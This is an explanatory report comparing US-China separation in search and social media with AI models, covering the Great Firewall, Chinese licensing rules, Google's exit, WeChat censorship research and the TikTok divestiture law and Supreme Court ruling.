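# Digital separation between the United States and China, and whether AI will be more integrated than search and social media

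## What it means for two digital ecosystems to be separate

Most people in China search the web with Baidu and message their friends on Weixin, the mainland version of WeChat. Most people in the United States use Google and apps from Meta and a few other companies. The two sets of services overlap very little. Commentators have talked for years as if there were a Chinese internet and an American one.

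Artificial intelligence is harder to classify as separate or integrated. A person in Shanghai cannot normally open ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, but an American company can download Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, and run it on its own servers without contacting Alibaba.

Chinese access to American AI varies by customer and product, which complicates the ChatGPT half of that contrast. Both sides restrict ChatGPT itself. China has long blocked it, and *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, OpenAI's list of supported locations, leaves China out. In July 2024 OpenAI also cut off Chinese developers who were building their own products on its models, as GZERO Media reported in *OpenAI blocks access in China*. Yet the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *微软向字节腾讯等出售AI模型 赚取丰厚利润* (2026) that Microsoft was selling AI models to ByteDance, Tencent and other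 big Chinese technology companies at a large profit.

### How a model reaches its users

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Companies measure and price the use of models by the token. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a file of numbers (many billions in the larger models) that the developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model without anything more from the people who trained it.

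OpenAI keeps the weights of its main ChatGPT models to itself. These are closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service or an approved partner such as Microsoft. Consumers use an app, while software companies use an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to a model on someone else's servers and get answers back. Running a model on servers and answering those requests is called hosting. Because a host can turn any customer away, OpenAI could shut out Chinese developers in a day.

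Anybody can host an open-weight model. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), uses the term for models whose weights are free to download, use and modify. The developer usually keeps the training data and code private, so "open" covers less than it does in open-source software. Licences can also restrict use. Alibaba limited some versions of its 2024 model, Qwen 2.5, to research, but released Qwen3 in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model quite freely.

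A company that has a model's weights can also train it further, for example on its own insurance claims. This is called fine-tuning, and it produces a derivative of the original model. Fine-tuning brought American technology into China before it spread Chinese technology abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese labs started by building on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Distillation connects models more loosely. A developer collects one model's answers and trains another model on them, which requires enough access to ask many questions but not the weights. A closed model can therefore influence a foreign competitor even if its owner refuses to sell abroad.

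A model is conventionally classed as Chinese or American by where the organisation that released it is headquartered, regardless of where the model runs. This works less well for models built on other models. If a Boston startup fine-tunes Qwen3 and publishes the result, the new model counts as American, though most of its capabilities come from the original, which was developed by Hangzhou-based Alibaba.

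### Five layers and three tests

People who study the internet learned some time ago to say which part of it they meant. Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), in *Internet Fragmentation*, a paper for the World Economic Forum, took the engineers' usual four-layer picture of the network and added a fifth layer for content and transactions. A comparison of AI with search and social media needs a slightly different set:

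- Chips and cloud: the processors that train and run models, and the data centres that rent them out.
- Models: the weights, or access to a model through an API.
- Developer tools: the software and websites that programmers build with.
- Consumer services: the apps and sites that ordinary people open.
- Content and users: what people can read there, and whom they can reach.

Calling two digital ecosystems separate means little unless the claim refers to a specific layer. A layer is separate when people and firms in one country cannot or, in practice, do not use technology from the other. It is integrated when people in both countries use the same technology, build on it and depend on it.

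Three tests help to place a layer between those two poles. The first is whether people can access the technology at all. Laws, network filters and a company's own terms of service can each prevent access, though often not completely. Some people in China, for example, reach ChatGPT with software that routes their traffic through another country.

Separation also depends on actual use. A service that is open to everyone but that hardly anyone uses is separate in practice. Use of open-weight models is hard to measure because people can run them on any adequate machine and, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, no central source has complete data.

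The remaining test is whether losing access would hurt users. That depends on what substitutes exist and how much time and money users would lose by switching. A company that could replace a Chinese model with an American one over a weekend doesn't really depend on the Chinese model. This test is the hardest to apply because access is rarely cut off, so outages and sudden bans are about the best evidence available.

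### Splinternets, self-sufficiency and one-way dependence

The popular word for a divided internet is "splinternet". Clyde Wayne Crews, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, coined it in 2001, according to Open Canada, and he meant it favorably. In the version that Cato published, he wanted more internets so that there could be less regulation. Private owners would run parallel networks, each with its own rules on privacy or pornography, and people would choose the ones they liked. Twenty years later, the word mostly meant borders that governments impose. In *The Splinternet*, the text of a January 2020 lecture, Lemley (2021) argued that the internet was returning to walled gardens, increasingly divided along national boundaries.

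A splinternet, taken literally, would be a network that no longer connects, which has not happened between China and the United States. Drake and colleagues distinguish fragmentation "of" the internet, where the underlying technical systems stop working together, from fragmentation "on" the internet, where those systems work but governments or companies restrict what people do with them. China's filtering of foreign sites is mostly the second kind. The Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations body, has a similar scheme. Digital Watch's *Main Session*, a summary of one of the forum's meetings, records the speakers' view that the technical layer remained largely whole while users' experience had already fragmented in many ways. Open-weight models need the technical layer to stay whole, because a model published in Hangzhou reaches Ohio over the same cables as other internet traffic.

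The best-known forecast of a split came in September 2018 from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Asked whether the internet might break into three or four pieces over the next 10 to 15 years, Schmidt said it was more likely to split in two, with China leading one half and the United States the other (Fox Business, *Eric Schmidt, ex-Google CEO, sees US, China internet split*). GZERO Media (2018) replied that in many ways this had already happened, since China began filtering web traffic in the 1990s. Both could be right, because Schmidt did not say which layer of the internet would split. Consumer services had already split by 2018, but the underlying network still has not in 2026. Schmidt's forecast also came four years before ChatGPT and was about services that people log in to. Lemley made a bolder forecast, that companies like Baidu and WeChat would increasingly run the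 internet in Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. That has not happened in search, where Google still leads in all four countries.

Self-sufficiency is different from separation. A country is self-sufficient at a layer if it could get by on its own products, whether or not it chooses to. The United States makes the strongest AI models in the world, but American firms still download China's Qwen, so the country is both self-sufficient in models and partly integrated with China. A country can also be cut off without being self-sufficient, in which case it goes without. Self-sufficiency does affect the loss test, because a country with good domestic substitutes loses less when it is cut off.

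Two ecosystems can share a lot of technology without being integrated if the dependence runs only one way. Chinese and American labs have both trained models on chips from the American company Nvidia. But in October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China, and China had no comparable product to withhold in return. When only one side can cut off the other, heavy use of shared technology is a poor guide to how long the arrangement will last.

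### Four hard cases

WeChat is two services, though it looks like one Chinese app that works in both countries. According to WeChat's website, people with mainland Chinese phone numbers are Weixin users, everyone else is a WeChat user, and different companies within the Tencent group run the two services under different terms. Users of one can still message and call users of the other. In its accounts, Tencent reports only a combined total of monthly users, 1,418 million at the end of 2025, so the figure doesn't show how many are abroad.

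*One App, Two Systems* (2016), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tested 26,821 sensitive keywords in WeChat chats between accounts with mainland Chinese, Canadian and American phone numbers. In group chats, Tencent's servers silently dropped a mainland user's message if it contained "six four" (the date of the Tiananmen killings), "student" and "democracy movement" together, though each phrase got through alone. The filter applied only to accounts first registered with a mainland number, and it stayed even if the owner later linked a foreign one, so people who emigrate and keep their old accounts are still censored.

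The two services turned out to share infrastructure. For *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), Citizen Lab researchers made banned documents and images with new digital fingerprints, which nobody had sent over the app before. The filter missed a new document the first time it went to a mainland account, which the researchers had seen at least 100 times without exception. When they first sent the document among three Canadian accounts and then to a mainland account, the filter caught it immediately in all three tries. It also caught all 60 images sent among the Canadian accounts first, compared with 49 of 60 without that step. Three documents is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain unless Tencent was scanning the Canadians' files and using what it found to censor people in China. WeChat's assurance that chats stay on users' own devices does not rule this out, since a filter can work from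 a stored fingerprint without storing the chat.

WeChat and Weixin have integrated software and their users can reach each other, but their content rules are separate. The loss test has opposite results for different people. Someone in California whose parents use Weixin could not replace WeChat with another app unless the parents switched too. Most other Americans would not notice if WeChat disappeared.

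Bing, Microsoft's search engine, kept running in China after Google left. In *Bing Overtakes Google in China's PC Search Market*, zhangxinyue cites data from the analytics firm Statcounter that put Bing at 40.23% of desktop searches in June 2025. On phones, where Baidu dominates, the marketing agency The Egg puts Bing's share at 6% in 2025, down from 18.6% in 2024. Shares that vary this much may be unreliable, but Bing clearly has many users in China.

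It is less clear whether Chinese users would miss Bing. When it became inaccessible in China in January 2019, apparently through a technical mistake, users complained loudly on social media (Fortune, 2019). The complaints show annoyance but not much dependence, since Baidu was easily available. Microsoft could also manage without China, which brings in about 1.5% of its revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft China is now 1.5% of revenue, and 15 offices gone*), and the company considered leaving in 2023.

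At the content layer, Bing in China is a Chinese search engine, and its American ownership does not give users there more freedom. Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023) found that Baidu had more censorship rules than Bing, but that Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. The separation was also incomplete, because Chinese censorship affected users abroad. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) found Chinese political censorship in the search suggestions that Bing showed to people in North America. The search engine DuckDuckGo had the same gaps because it takes its suggestions from Bing.

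GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, comes closest to passing all three tests. It generally opens from the mainland, though it is slow and sometimes unreliable. Chinese developers publish there, including adaptations of Meta's Llama to the Chinese language. When China's filters blocked GitHub in January 2013, programmers protested and access came back within days, which is stronger evidence that losing the service would hurt than anything in Bing's history. Gitee, a Chinese alternative, has since made a block less disruptive. Washington could also cut off access. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions, and it would have to do the same to China if Washington ordered it.

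A final example is an insurer in Ohio that sends its requests to Qwen3 through an American cloud company with a data centre in Virginia. The chips, the cloud, the insurer's app and its customers are all American or under American control, but the model is Chinese. Alibaba receives no payment and sees none of the requests, and if it disappeared tomorrow, the servers in Virginia would keep answering. The insurer would lose only the next version of Qwen. That loss would not matter on the first day but would matter more with every month that other models improved, so the result of the loss test for open weights depends on how long after the loss it is applied. Unlike a WeChat call between California and Chengdu, which works only while both countries keep cooperating, the insurer's use of Qwen3 needed China's cooperation only once, when somebody downloaded the file.

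## Separation by blocking and licensing: search and social media in China

A search engine or social network works only while its users can reach the company's servers. Each Google search sends a new request to Google's servers, and Facebook stores posts on its own. These servers are outside mainland China, so the Chinese government, which controls the country's international internet connections, can block requests to them at the border. Traffic to a service with servers inside China never reaches the border, so the government regulates these services through licences and by holding companies responsible for what their users write.

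### One way out of the country

In February 1996, when very few Chinese people had ever been online, the State Council (the country's cabinet) issued the *Provisional Regulation of the People's Republic of China* (1996) on connecting to foreign networks. Article 6 requires any network with a direct foreign connection to use channels that the telecommunications ministry provides, according to a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Three state-controlled telecoms companies and one academic research network now own the international gateways, according to Domino Theory's *The Economic Impact of Censorship in China*. Unlike American companies, private Chinese companies cannot route traffic abroad on their own.

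That layout lets one set of equipment cover the whole country. *Mind the IP Gap* (2025), a study of how censors interfere with internet addresses, contrasts China with India and Russia, where governments pass blocking orders to regional internet providers and get uneven results.

The filtering equipment at the Chinese gateways, known as the Great Firewall, grew out of Golden Shield, a security project of the late 1990s. It interferes with the messages computers exchange before a web page loads. When a student in Wuhan types youtube.com, for example, the student's computer first has to look up the site's numeric address. If the lookup crosses the border, the equipment detects the name and sends back a wrong address. The genuine answer still comes, but the forged one arrives sooner, and the computer accepts the first answer it receives. China was already doing this in 2002, when all the forged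 replies contained the same wrong address.

If the student gets the right IP address from somewhere else, the gateways can block all traffic to it. This method is crude because one address may serve many unrelated websites.

The equipment can also inspect the connection itself. On unencrypted pages, it can read everything, including individual keywords. Most websites now encrypt their pages, but a browser normally still sends the site's name in readable form when it opens the connection. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) reports that if this name is on the blocklist, the equipment sends both computers a forged signal that ends the connection. For some sites, it then discards all traffic between the two computers for up to 350 seconds, so retrying immediately doesn't help.

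Hoang and Feamster tested 1.02 billion domain names from February 2022 to September 2023. They found 943,000 domains blocked on unencrypted connections and 55,000 on encrypted ones, which take more effort to inspect. Some blocking rules were too broad. A rule against the Tor Project, which makes anonymous browsing software, once matched any name ending in "torproject.org" and so also blocked mentorproject.org. Such rules affected more than 41,000 harmless sites before the censors tightened them.

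Most of those domains are obscure, so tests of popular sites better show what people miss. In *A Wall Behind A Wall*, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025) tested connections from seven Chinese cities using the 10,000 most popular site names. About 479 of the names (under 5%), including those of Google and YouTube, failed whenever the traffic left the country. Connections between Chinese cities were not blocked, except in Henan province, whose own firewall blocked an average of 122 of these sites even when the server was elsewhere in China.

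People get around these controls with virtual private networks (VPNs), which some also use to reach ChatGPT. The Great Firewall looks for VPN traffic too and blocks much of it, but never all. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, argues that it doesn't need to block all of it. In an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Roberts said that most internet users are impatient, so making some information slightly harder to reach has a big effect on what they read.

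### Licences and liability

Companies that serve Chinese users from inside China deal with regulators rather than filters. The *Internet Information Service Management Measures*, which date from 2000 and are translated by DigiChina, set the basic rules. Anyone offering news, publishing, education or medical information online needs approval from the ministry in charge of that field. A commercial service also needs an operating permit, and to apply for one it must show that it has a business plan and adequate security. Separate rules from 2001 limited foreign investors to half of a company holding this kind of permit, so an American firm needed a Chinese partner.

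Hosting companies do much of the enforcement. Hoang and Feamster rented cloud servers from Alibaba and Tencent and found that both companies intercepted unencrypted requests for unregistered sites and sent visitors to a warning page. Alibaba did this for 7.8 million domains and Tencent for 6.8 million, including example.com, an empty page meant for use in manuals.

A permit comes with duties to control content. Article 15 of the 2000 rules lists nine kinds of forbidden content, including anything that harms national unity, spreads rumours or subverts state power. Under Article 16, a company that finds such content must stop transmitting it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, repeats this duty and lets regulators fine a company, suspend its business or cancel its permit. In the United States, by contrast, Section 230, a provision from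 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

The nine categories are vague, and a company that guesses wrong can lose its business, so companies have reason to delete too much. The keyword filters that Citizen Lab found in WeChat are one result. In 2020 testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, described Chinese censorship as often unwritten and arbitrary, with private firms left to enforce it. The foundation thought the lack of written rules was partly deliberate, since written rules are easier to challenge at the World Trade Organization.

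### From google.cn to LinkedIn

Google began offering search in Chinese in 2000, using servers abroad. China blocked the site for about two weeks in September 2002, and it was slow and unreliable afterwards. In January 2006 Google opened google.cn on servers inside China, removed results the authorities objected to, and put a notice on the page when it did so. It did not host Gmail in China, so the police could not demand users' messages from a local office.

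American social networks never reached an arrangement like that. YouTube stopped loading in China in March 2009, after a video on the site seemed to show police beating Tibetans. Twitter became inaccessible in June, two days before the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, and again in July, when riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed almost 200 people. China blocked Facebook that same week. Fanfou, a Chinese imitation of Twitter, also went offline for more than a year. In August the news portal Sina launched Weibo, a similar service with staff to delete posts.

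In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and targeted the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, and said it would no longer censor its search results. On 22 March it began redirecting visitors from google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, where mainland rules did not apply. The Great Firewall then censored searches instead, breaking the connection when a user searched for a forbidden phrase. In June, when Google's Chinese permit came up for renewal, the authorities objected to the automatic redirection. Google replaced it with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, and the authorities renewed its permit.

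Google left China's search market in 2010, but Chinese users could still reach it, with some trouble, for four more years. Zheng and Wang (2020) record in *Shadow of the great firewall* that the search engine and all its sister services became unreachable at the same time on 1 June 2014, three days before the Tiananmen anniversary. They remain blocked. China also blocked Instagram in September 2014, during street protests in Hong Kong, WhatsApp in 2017, and the last language editions of Wikipedia in 2019.

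LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft now owns, lasted longer because it complied with Chinese censorship. It opened a Chinese version in 2014 and hid posts and profiles that the authorities disliked, including those of some foreign journalists. In October 2021 Microsoft announced that it would close this version, citing a harder operating environment and greater compliance demands. Its replacement in China, which listed jobs but had no feed of posts, closed in 2023.

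Chinese search and social media companies grew up alongside the blocking and licensing. Baidu, founded in 2000, was already the market leader when Google moved to Hong Kong. Weibo had about 590 million monthly users at the end of 2024. Tencent launched WeChat in January 2011 and filled it with contacts from QQ, an older messaging program that most young Chinese people already used.

### Control, protection or better products

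Political control explains the timing of the blocks, which followed riots and protests or came just before anniversaries. The blocks also affected sources that compete with no Chinese business worth protecting, such as human rights groups, and Chinese companies such as Fanfou. Foreign firms whose services carry little political discussion mostly kept their access.

It is harder to say how much the government also wanted to protect Chinese firms. ITIF, the think tank that testified to the Senate, calls the firewall a trade barrier and says it hurt Google's search business and Amazon's cloud business. Technology companies help fund ITIF, but academic work supports its claim about the firewall's effects. *Essays on Institution and Innovation*, Zhou's 2025 doctoral thesis at MIT, compares Chinese apps before and after the government blocked a foreign app that they could replace. The substitutes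 gained 30% more users. Two years later, the companies behind them had also increased their in-house technical development by 14%. Zhou measured this from the apps' code and attributed it largely to the extra user data.

Sun (2024), in *Blocking the Giants*, examined whether the firewall left Chinese people better off by modeling the app market with and without it. The model assumes that apps with similar descriptions compete most closely. Sun estimated that the firewall raised real incomes by 1.05% because profits stayed in China, but that people had worse apps to spend their leisure on and got 29% less enjoyment from apps. With a weight of three quarters on income and one quarter on leisure, the firewall left Chinese consumers 7.5% worse off overall. That figure depends heavily on the weighting, since leisure accounts for all of the loss.

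Neither Zhou nor Sun shows that protection was the aim, because blocking foreign companies only to suppress dissent would have helped Baidu and Tencent just as much. Facebook's failure to get back in is better evidence of a protective motive, though it is also consistent with a concern about dissent alone. Mark Zuckerberg courted Chinese leaders for years, and in 2016 the New York Times reported that Facebook had built software that could suppress posts in particular countries. In July 2018 Facebook registered a subsidiary in Hangzhou, but the registration vanished from the government's website within about a day. If officials objected only to the posts, a company prepared to censor them might have got further. But officials may have doubted that a company in California would keep obeying them in a crisis, whereas Tencent's managers live in Shenzhen and have less choice.

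Chinese products may simply have been better for Chinese users. The failures of two American companies, eBay and Uber, support this, since the firewall blocked neither. eBay bought EachNet, China's leading auction site, and had full control of it by 2003. Alibaba opened its rival Taobao that year, charged sellers nothing, let buyers chat with them, and held the payment until the goods arrived. eBay moved EachNet onto its global platform, with servers abroad, and lost local features and customers in the process. At the end of 2006 it handed the site to a joint venture under a Chinese partner. Uber entered China in 2014 and was soon losing more than a billion dollars a year there in a price war with Didi. In August 2016 it sold its Chinese business to Didi for a stake of about 18%.

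Uber did not compete on entirely equal terms, because Tencent, which owned part of Didi, blocked Uber's accounts on WeChat. Still, Uber and the others were large, rich companies with legal access to the market, and they lost it. WeChat also won its market against a foreign rival, WhatsApp, which remained available in China until 2017. By then WeChat had more than 900 million users. Baidu had close to 60% of the search market at the end of 2009, against about a third for Google.

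The strength of local companies does not explain how complete the separation became. South Korea has strong local companies and no firewall against American sites. Naver leads there in search and KakaoTalk in messaging, yet Koreans also use Google, YouTube and Instagram widely. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, counted how many of the ten most visited websites in several places were domestic as of 2017. All ten were in China, compared with five in Taiwan, four in Hong Kong and three in South Korea. Without blocking, Baidu and WeChat would probably still lead in China, but Google and Instagram would be substantial competitors. Political control best explains why those competitors are missing, and the profits of Chinese firms gave officials little reason to regret their absence.

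### Habit, demand and cost

The sudden block of Instagram on 29 September 2014 was an accidental experiment on whether Chinese users wanted the services they had lost. Will Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied it in 2018, using posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Because the block was total, anyone still posting from the mainland had to be using a VPN.

In Hobbs and Roberts's sample, an average of 6,368 people a day posted from mainland China before the block and 3,376 afterwards, so almost half gave up at once and the other 53% found a way round it. VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China by the next day. A VPN also gave people access to the rest of the blocked internet. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600% that day, and most of them followed entertainers and athletes. Views of Chinese-language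 Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, including those on the Tiananmen killings, also rose sharply. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which a block can widen access for people who care enough about what they have lost to learn how to evade it.

People who tag their location aren't typical users, and the estimate that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram is rough, but it is clear enough that many did. Google may have fared differently because China had made it slow and unreliable for four years before blocking it, so fewer people still relied on it. Instagram also had no close Chinese equivalent at the time. Few people bother to get around a block that has lasted for years. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a given day, against about 1.7% in Hong Kong.

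Chen and Yang (American Economic Review, 2019) tested demand by removing the cost. They recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015. At the more prestigious one, 22% already used a VPN or something similar, and the researchers excluded those students. They gave about two thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market, worth $25 a month, and recorded which foreign sites they visited. Some of these students also got four months of encouragement to read foreign news, first through newsletters and then through small cash prizes for quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

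Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement ever switched it on. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free subscription to the video service Youku took it up within a week, so the offer itself wasn't the problem. Fewer than 5% of regular users of the tool often read foreign news.

With this encouragement, students who had switched on the tool went from almost no time on the New York Times to 5.6 minutes a week while the quizzes ran, and many kept reading after the prizes stopped. When the free subscription ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. The newsletters had made little difference without the quizzes, which suggests that the students knew foreign news existed but did not expect it to be worth their time. Reading it also lowered their trust in the Chinese government by 21.3%, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change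 Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre on China's economy.

This experiment measured demand for news, although people usually cite it as proof that Chinese students don't want the open internet. Chen and Yang report that regular users who received no encouragement spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, including 17.5 on Google, 9.1 on YouTube, 7.7 on Facebook and 7.1 on Twitter. These students evidently liked American search and social media once access was free. But they were a minority, about 40% of the group, and they attended some of the best universities in China. So there is real demand for Google in China, but not enough to overcome a fairly small cost.

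Zheng and Wang studied how the total block of Google in June 2014, rather than its withdrawal in 2010, affected invention in China. They compared American patent filings by inventors in China with similar filings by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, before and after the block. The economic value of inventions from China fell by about 8% relative to the others, or about $57,000 each. Inventors could still open most of the websites they needed, but Zheng and Wang argue that without Google they drew on ideas closer to what they already knew. The effect was smaller for inventors with many collaborators, because colleagues could tell them about work far from their own, and larger in fields close to basic science.

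China blocked many other foreign sites in the same weeks, so those blocks may account for some of the 8%. Google had also been declining in China for four years by 2014, so it would be odd if the main damage came that year. Kong and colleagues, in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, studied Google's 2010 exit instead and found a lasting fall in both the amount and the quality of innovation, though only among firms that relied on foreign knowledge. The two studies used different dates and comparisons and reached similar conclusions, so the effect is probably real, even if the $57,000 figure is too precise.

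Inventors, firms and readers each lost a little when Google left, and few could have said what they were missing. Chinese internet companies benefited, and the government faced less dissent online. No large group in China had much reason to press for Google's return.

### Why the split lasted

Only the company that owns Facebook can run it, so when China's internet gateways block traffic to the company's servers, everyone in China without a VPN loses access. Wikipedia, by contrast, lets anyone download and store the entire encyclopedia, so the 2019 block did not affect copies already in China. Those copies do go out of date, however, and a Chinese company that put one online would be responsible for every article in it.

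The single route out of the country made blocking easy. A foreign company that wanted to stay had to keep censoring a constant flow of posts for as long as it operated, in a language and political climate that its managers abroad understood poorly. Microsoft's record in China suggests that censorship demands are harder to accept for services that carry users' posts. The company accepted the demands on Bing, which lists other people's pages, but gave up LinkedIn's feed, where users publish their own posts. In 2023, China introduced separate licensing rules for chatbots, which produce new text for every user.

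Over time, network effects did more than the filters could to separate Chinese users from American platforms. Messaging and social media become more useful to each person as more people use them. The Instagram users who got VPNs in 2014 were the ones with the most likes and comments, who had the most to lose. The others moved their conversations to Chinese apps, and the longer they stayed, the more they would have given up by leaving. If China unblocked Facebook now, a new user in China would find few people to talk to.

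Search has weaker network effects than social media, because people don't need their friends to use the same search engine. But if Google returned to China, it would find that the internet there had changed since it left. Much of what Chinese people write and sell is now inside apps such as WeChat, where outside search engines cannot reach most of it.

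## Separation by ownership: TikTok in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Great Firewall. Many private companies own its connections to the rest of the world, and a general power to block foreign websites would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. When American officials decided that the Chinese-owned video app TikTok threatened national security, they tried to change its owner instead. The effort lasted from August 2020 to January 2026.

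### One company, two networks

ByteDance, a technology company based in Beijing, launched the short-video app Douyin in China in 2016 and TikTok, its counterpart for other countries, a year later. In both apps, a recommendation algorithm fills each user's feed based on what they watch, follow and comment on. The algorithm grew out of ByteDance's news app, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress.

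A Weixin user in Chengdu can message a WeChat user in California, but a Douyin user cannot follow a TikTok account. ByteDance does not offer TikTok in mainland China, so although TikTok had 170 million American users by 2024 and more than a billion worldwide, it never put Americans and mainland Chinese on one network. Its users and content were separate from China's before the US government acted against the app.

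The same company, ByteDance, was behind the apps in both countries. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), ByteDance developed and maintained TikTok's algorithm in China, and Chinese law requires the company to assist state intelligence work. A firm backed by China's internet regulator holds 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in China and has a seat on its board.

### The orders of 2020

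In August 2020 President Trump signed two orders against Chinese apps, one aimed at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the other at WeChat. The orders used a 1977 emergency powers law to prohibit transactions that the Commerce Department would specify, and the department's lists would have removed TikTok and WeChat from American app stores.

Judges stopped both bans before they took effect. A group of WeChat users sued in San Francisco, and in September 2020 federal magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled for them on the weekend the ban was due to start. Beeler accepted that many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app. In the TikTok cases, two other courts held that Trump had exceeded his powers under the emergency law, which does not let presidents regulate personal communications or the exchange of films, photographs and similar material. President Biden withdrew both orders in June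 2021.

A third order, also from August 2020, required ByteDance to sell whatever it used to run TikTok in the United States. ByteDance challenged it, and the court paused the case in 2021 so that the two sides could negotiate. ByteDance's offer, which became known as Project Texas, would store American users' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let American officials examine its code (Fortune, 2026). Oracle, an American software and cloud company, was a partner in the plan. Officials decided that the plan did not reduce the risk enough.

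### Beijing's say in a sale

On 28 August 2020, two weeks after the order to sell, two Chinese ministries revised the catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. As the law firm White & Case noted, one of the new entries covered "personalized information recommendation services" based on data analysis, a description that fits TikTok's feed.

Companies now needed approval before they could start negotiating exports of such technology, according to Caixin Global (2020), a Chinese business publication. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had 30 working days to decide. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said a buyer would need ByteDance's algorithm to keep TikTok running smoothly. ByteDance would have to sell or license it, and either would count as an export. Cui advised the company to consider suspending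 its talks.

MOFCOM denied that the change targeted any particular firm (CGTN, 2020, in *China*), and the revision did cover much else, adding 23 restricted items. But the timing makes the denial hard to believe. Even the state newspaper China Daily reported experts' view that the rule gave Beijing "a precise lever" over technology deals (He, 2020, in *Experts*).

Beijing later used that power. Trump said in April 2025 that China had backed out of a nearly finished TikTok deal because of new American tariffs. Washington could force ByteDance to give up its American business, but it could not make China hand over the technology it ran on. The Chinese government drafted another revision of the catalogue in 2026, which matters for AI models.

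### The 2024 law

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. The House had approved an earlier version by 352 votes to 65 in March, and the Senate passed the final one by 79 to 18. The law made it illegal to "distribute, maintain, or update" TikTok or any other ByteDance app in the United States. The president could extend the ban to other apps that let people share content, had more than a million monthly users, were run by a company under the control of China or another designated adversary, and posed a significant security threat.

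The penalties applied to companies that TikTok needed, such as app stores and hosting firms, not to its users. Fines could reach $5,000 per user, the journalist Charlie Savage reported, for a theoretical maximum of $850 billion across 170 million users.

ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture" by 19 January 2025, a deadline the president could extend once by up to 90 days. A sale qualified only if the president found that China no longer controlled the app, which meant among other things that Chinese owners held less than 20%. The president also had to find that the sale ruled out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. Because China's export catalogue kept the algorithm with ByteDance, it was unclear how any buyer could meet that condition and still have a working TikTok.

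### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case. The government had defended the law by arguing that China could use ByteDance to collect Americans' personal data and could secretly adjust the feed to influence what they saw.

The Court relied only on the concern about data collection. American judges apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to a law that restricts speech because of its content. Data collection has nothing to do with what the videos contain, so the Court applied a milder standard, intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The justices thought the law met this standard because TikTok could continue under a new owner. They also concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of the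 data concern alone, so they did not need to rule on the concern about secret manipulation.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result and was glad that the Court had avoided the manipulation argument, writing that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law against any other company would need its own analysis.

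### Was the law justified?

TikTok could collect a great deal of data, even about people who had never used it. If a user shared a phone's contact list, the app could read the contacts' names, photos and job titles. According to the U.S. government, ByteDance had declined to stop sending American data to China to train the algorithm. ByteDance also admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained data on American journalists while looking for the source of leaks. That was misconduct by the company's staff, and there is no public proof that the Chinese government has used TikTok this way, but the incident makes that risk less theoretical.

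TikTok's lawyers replied that China had more effective ways of gathering intelligence, and that the law ignored other apps that collected as much data. The Court answered that Congress may deal with a problem one part at a time. This settles the constitutional point but doesn't show whether the law made Americans much safer. The advocacy group Free Press objected that the justices had let data concerns justify restricting a platform used by 170 million people without deciding whether the First Amendment applied. Justice Sotomayor, who otherwise joined the opinion, thought it plainly applied.

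Users' response to the approaching deadline weakened the government's case more than any of these arguments did. Many Americans joined Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social app that had not divided its users into two networks. There they began talking with mainland Chinese users, which TikTok had never made possible. Xiaohongshu was at least as exposed to Beijing as TikTok, but the law did not cover it unless the president acted.

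TikTok shut itself down for less than a day and returned on 19 January, after Trump, who was about to return to office, promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google waited until 13 February to restore it to their stores, as Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* describes. People who already had the app could use it in the meantime because its servers were running again.

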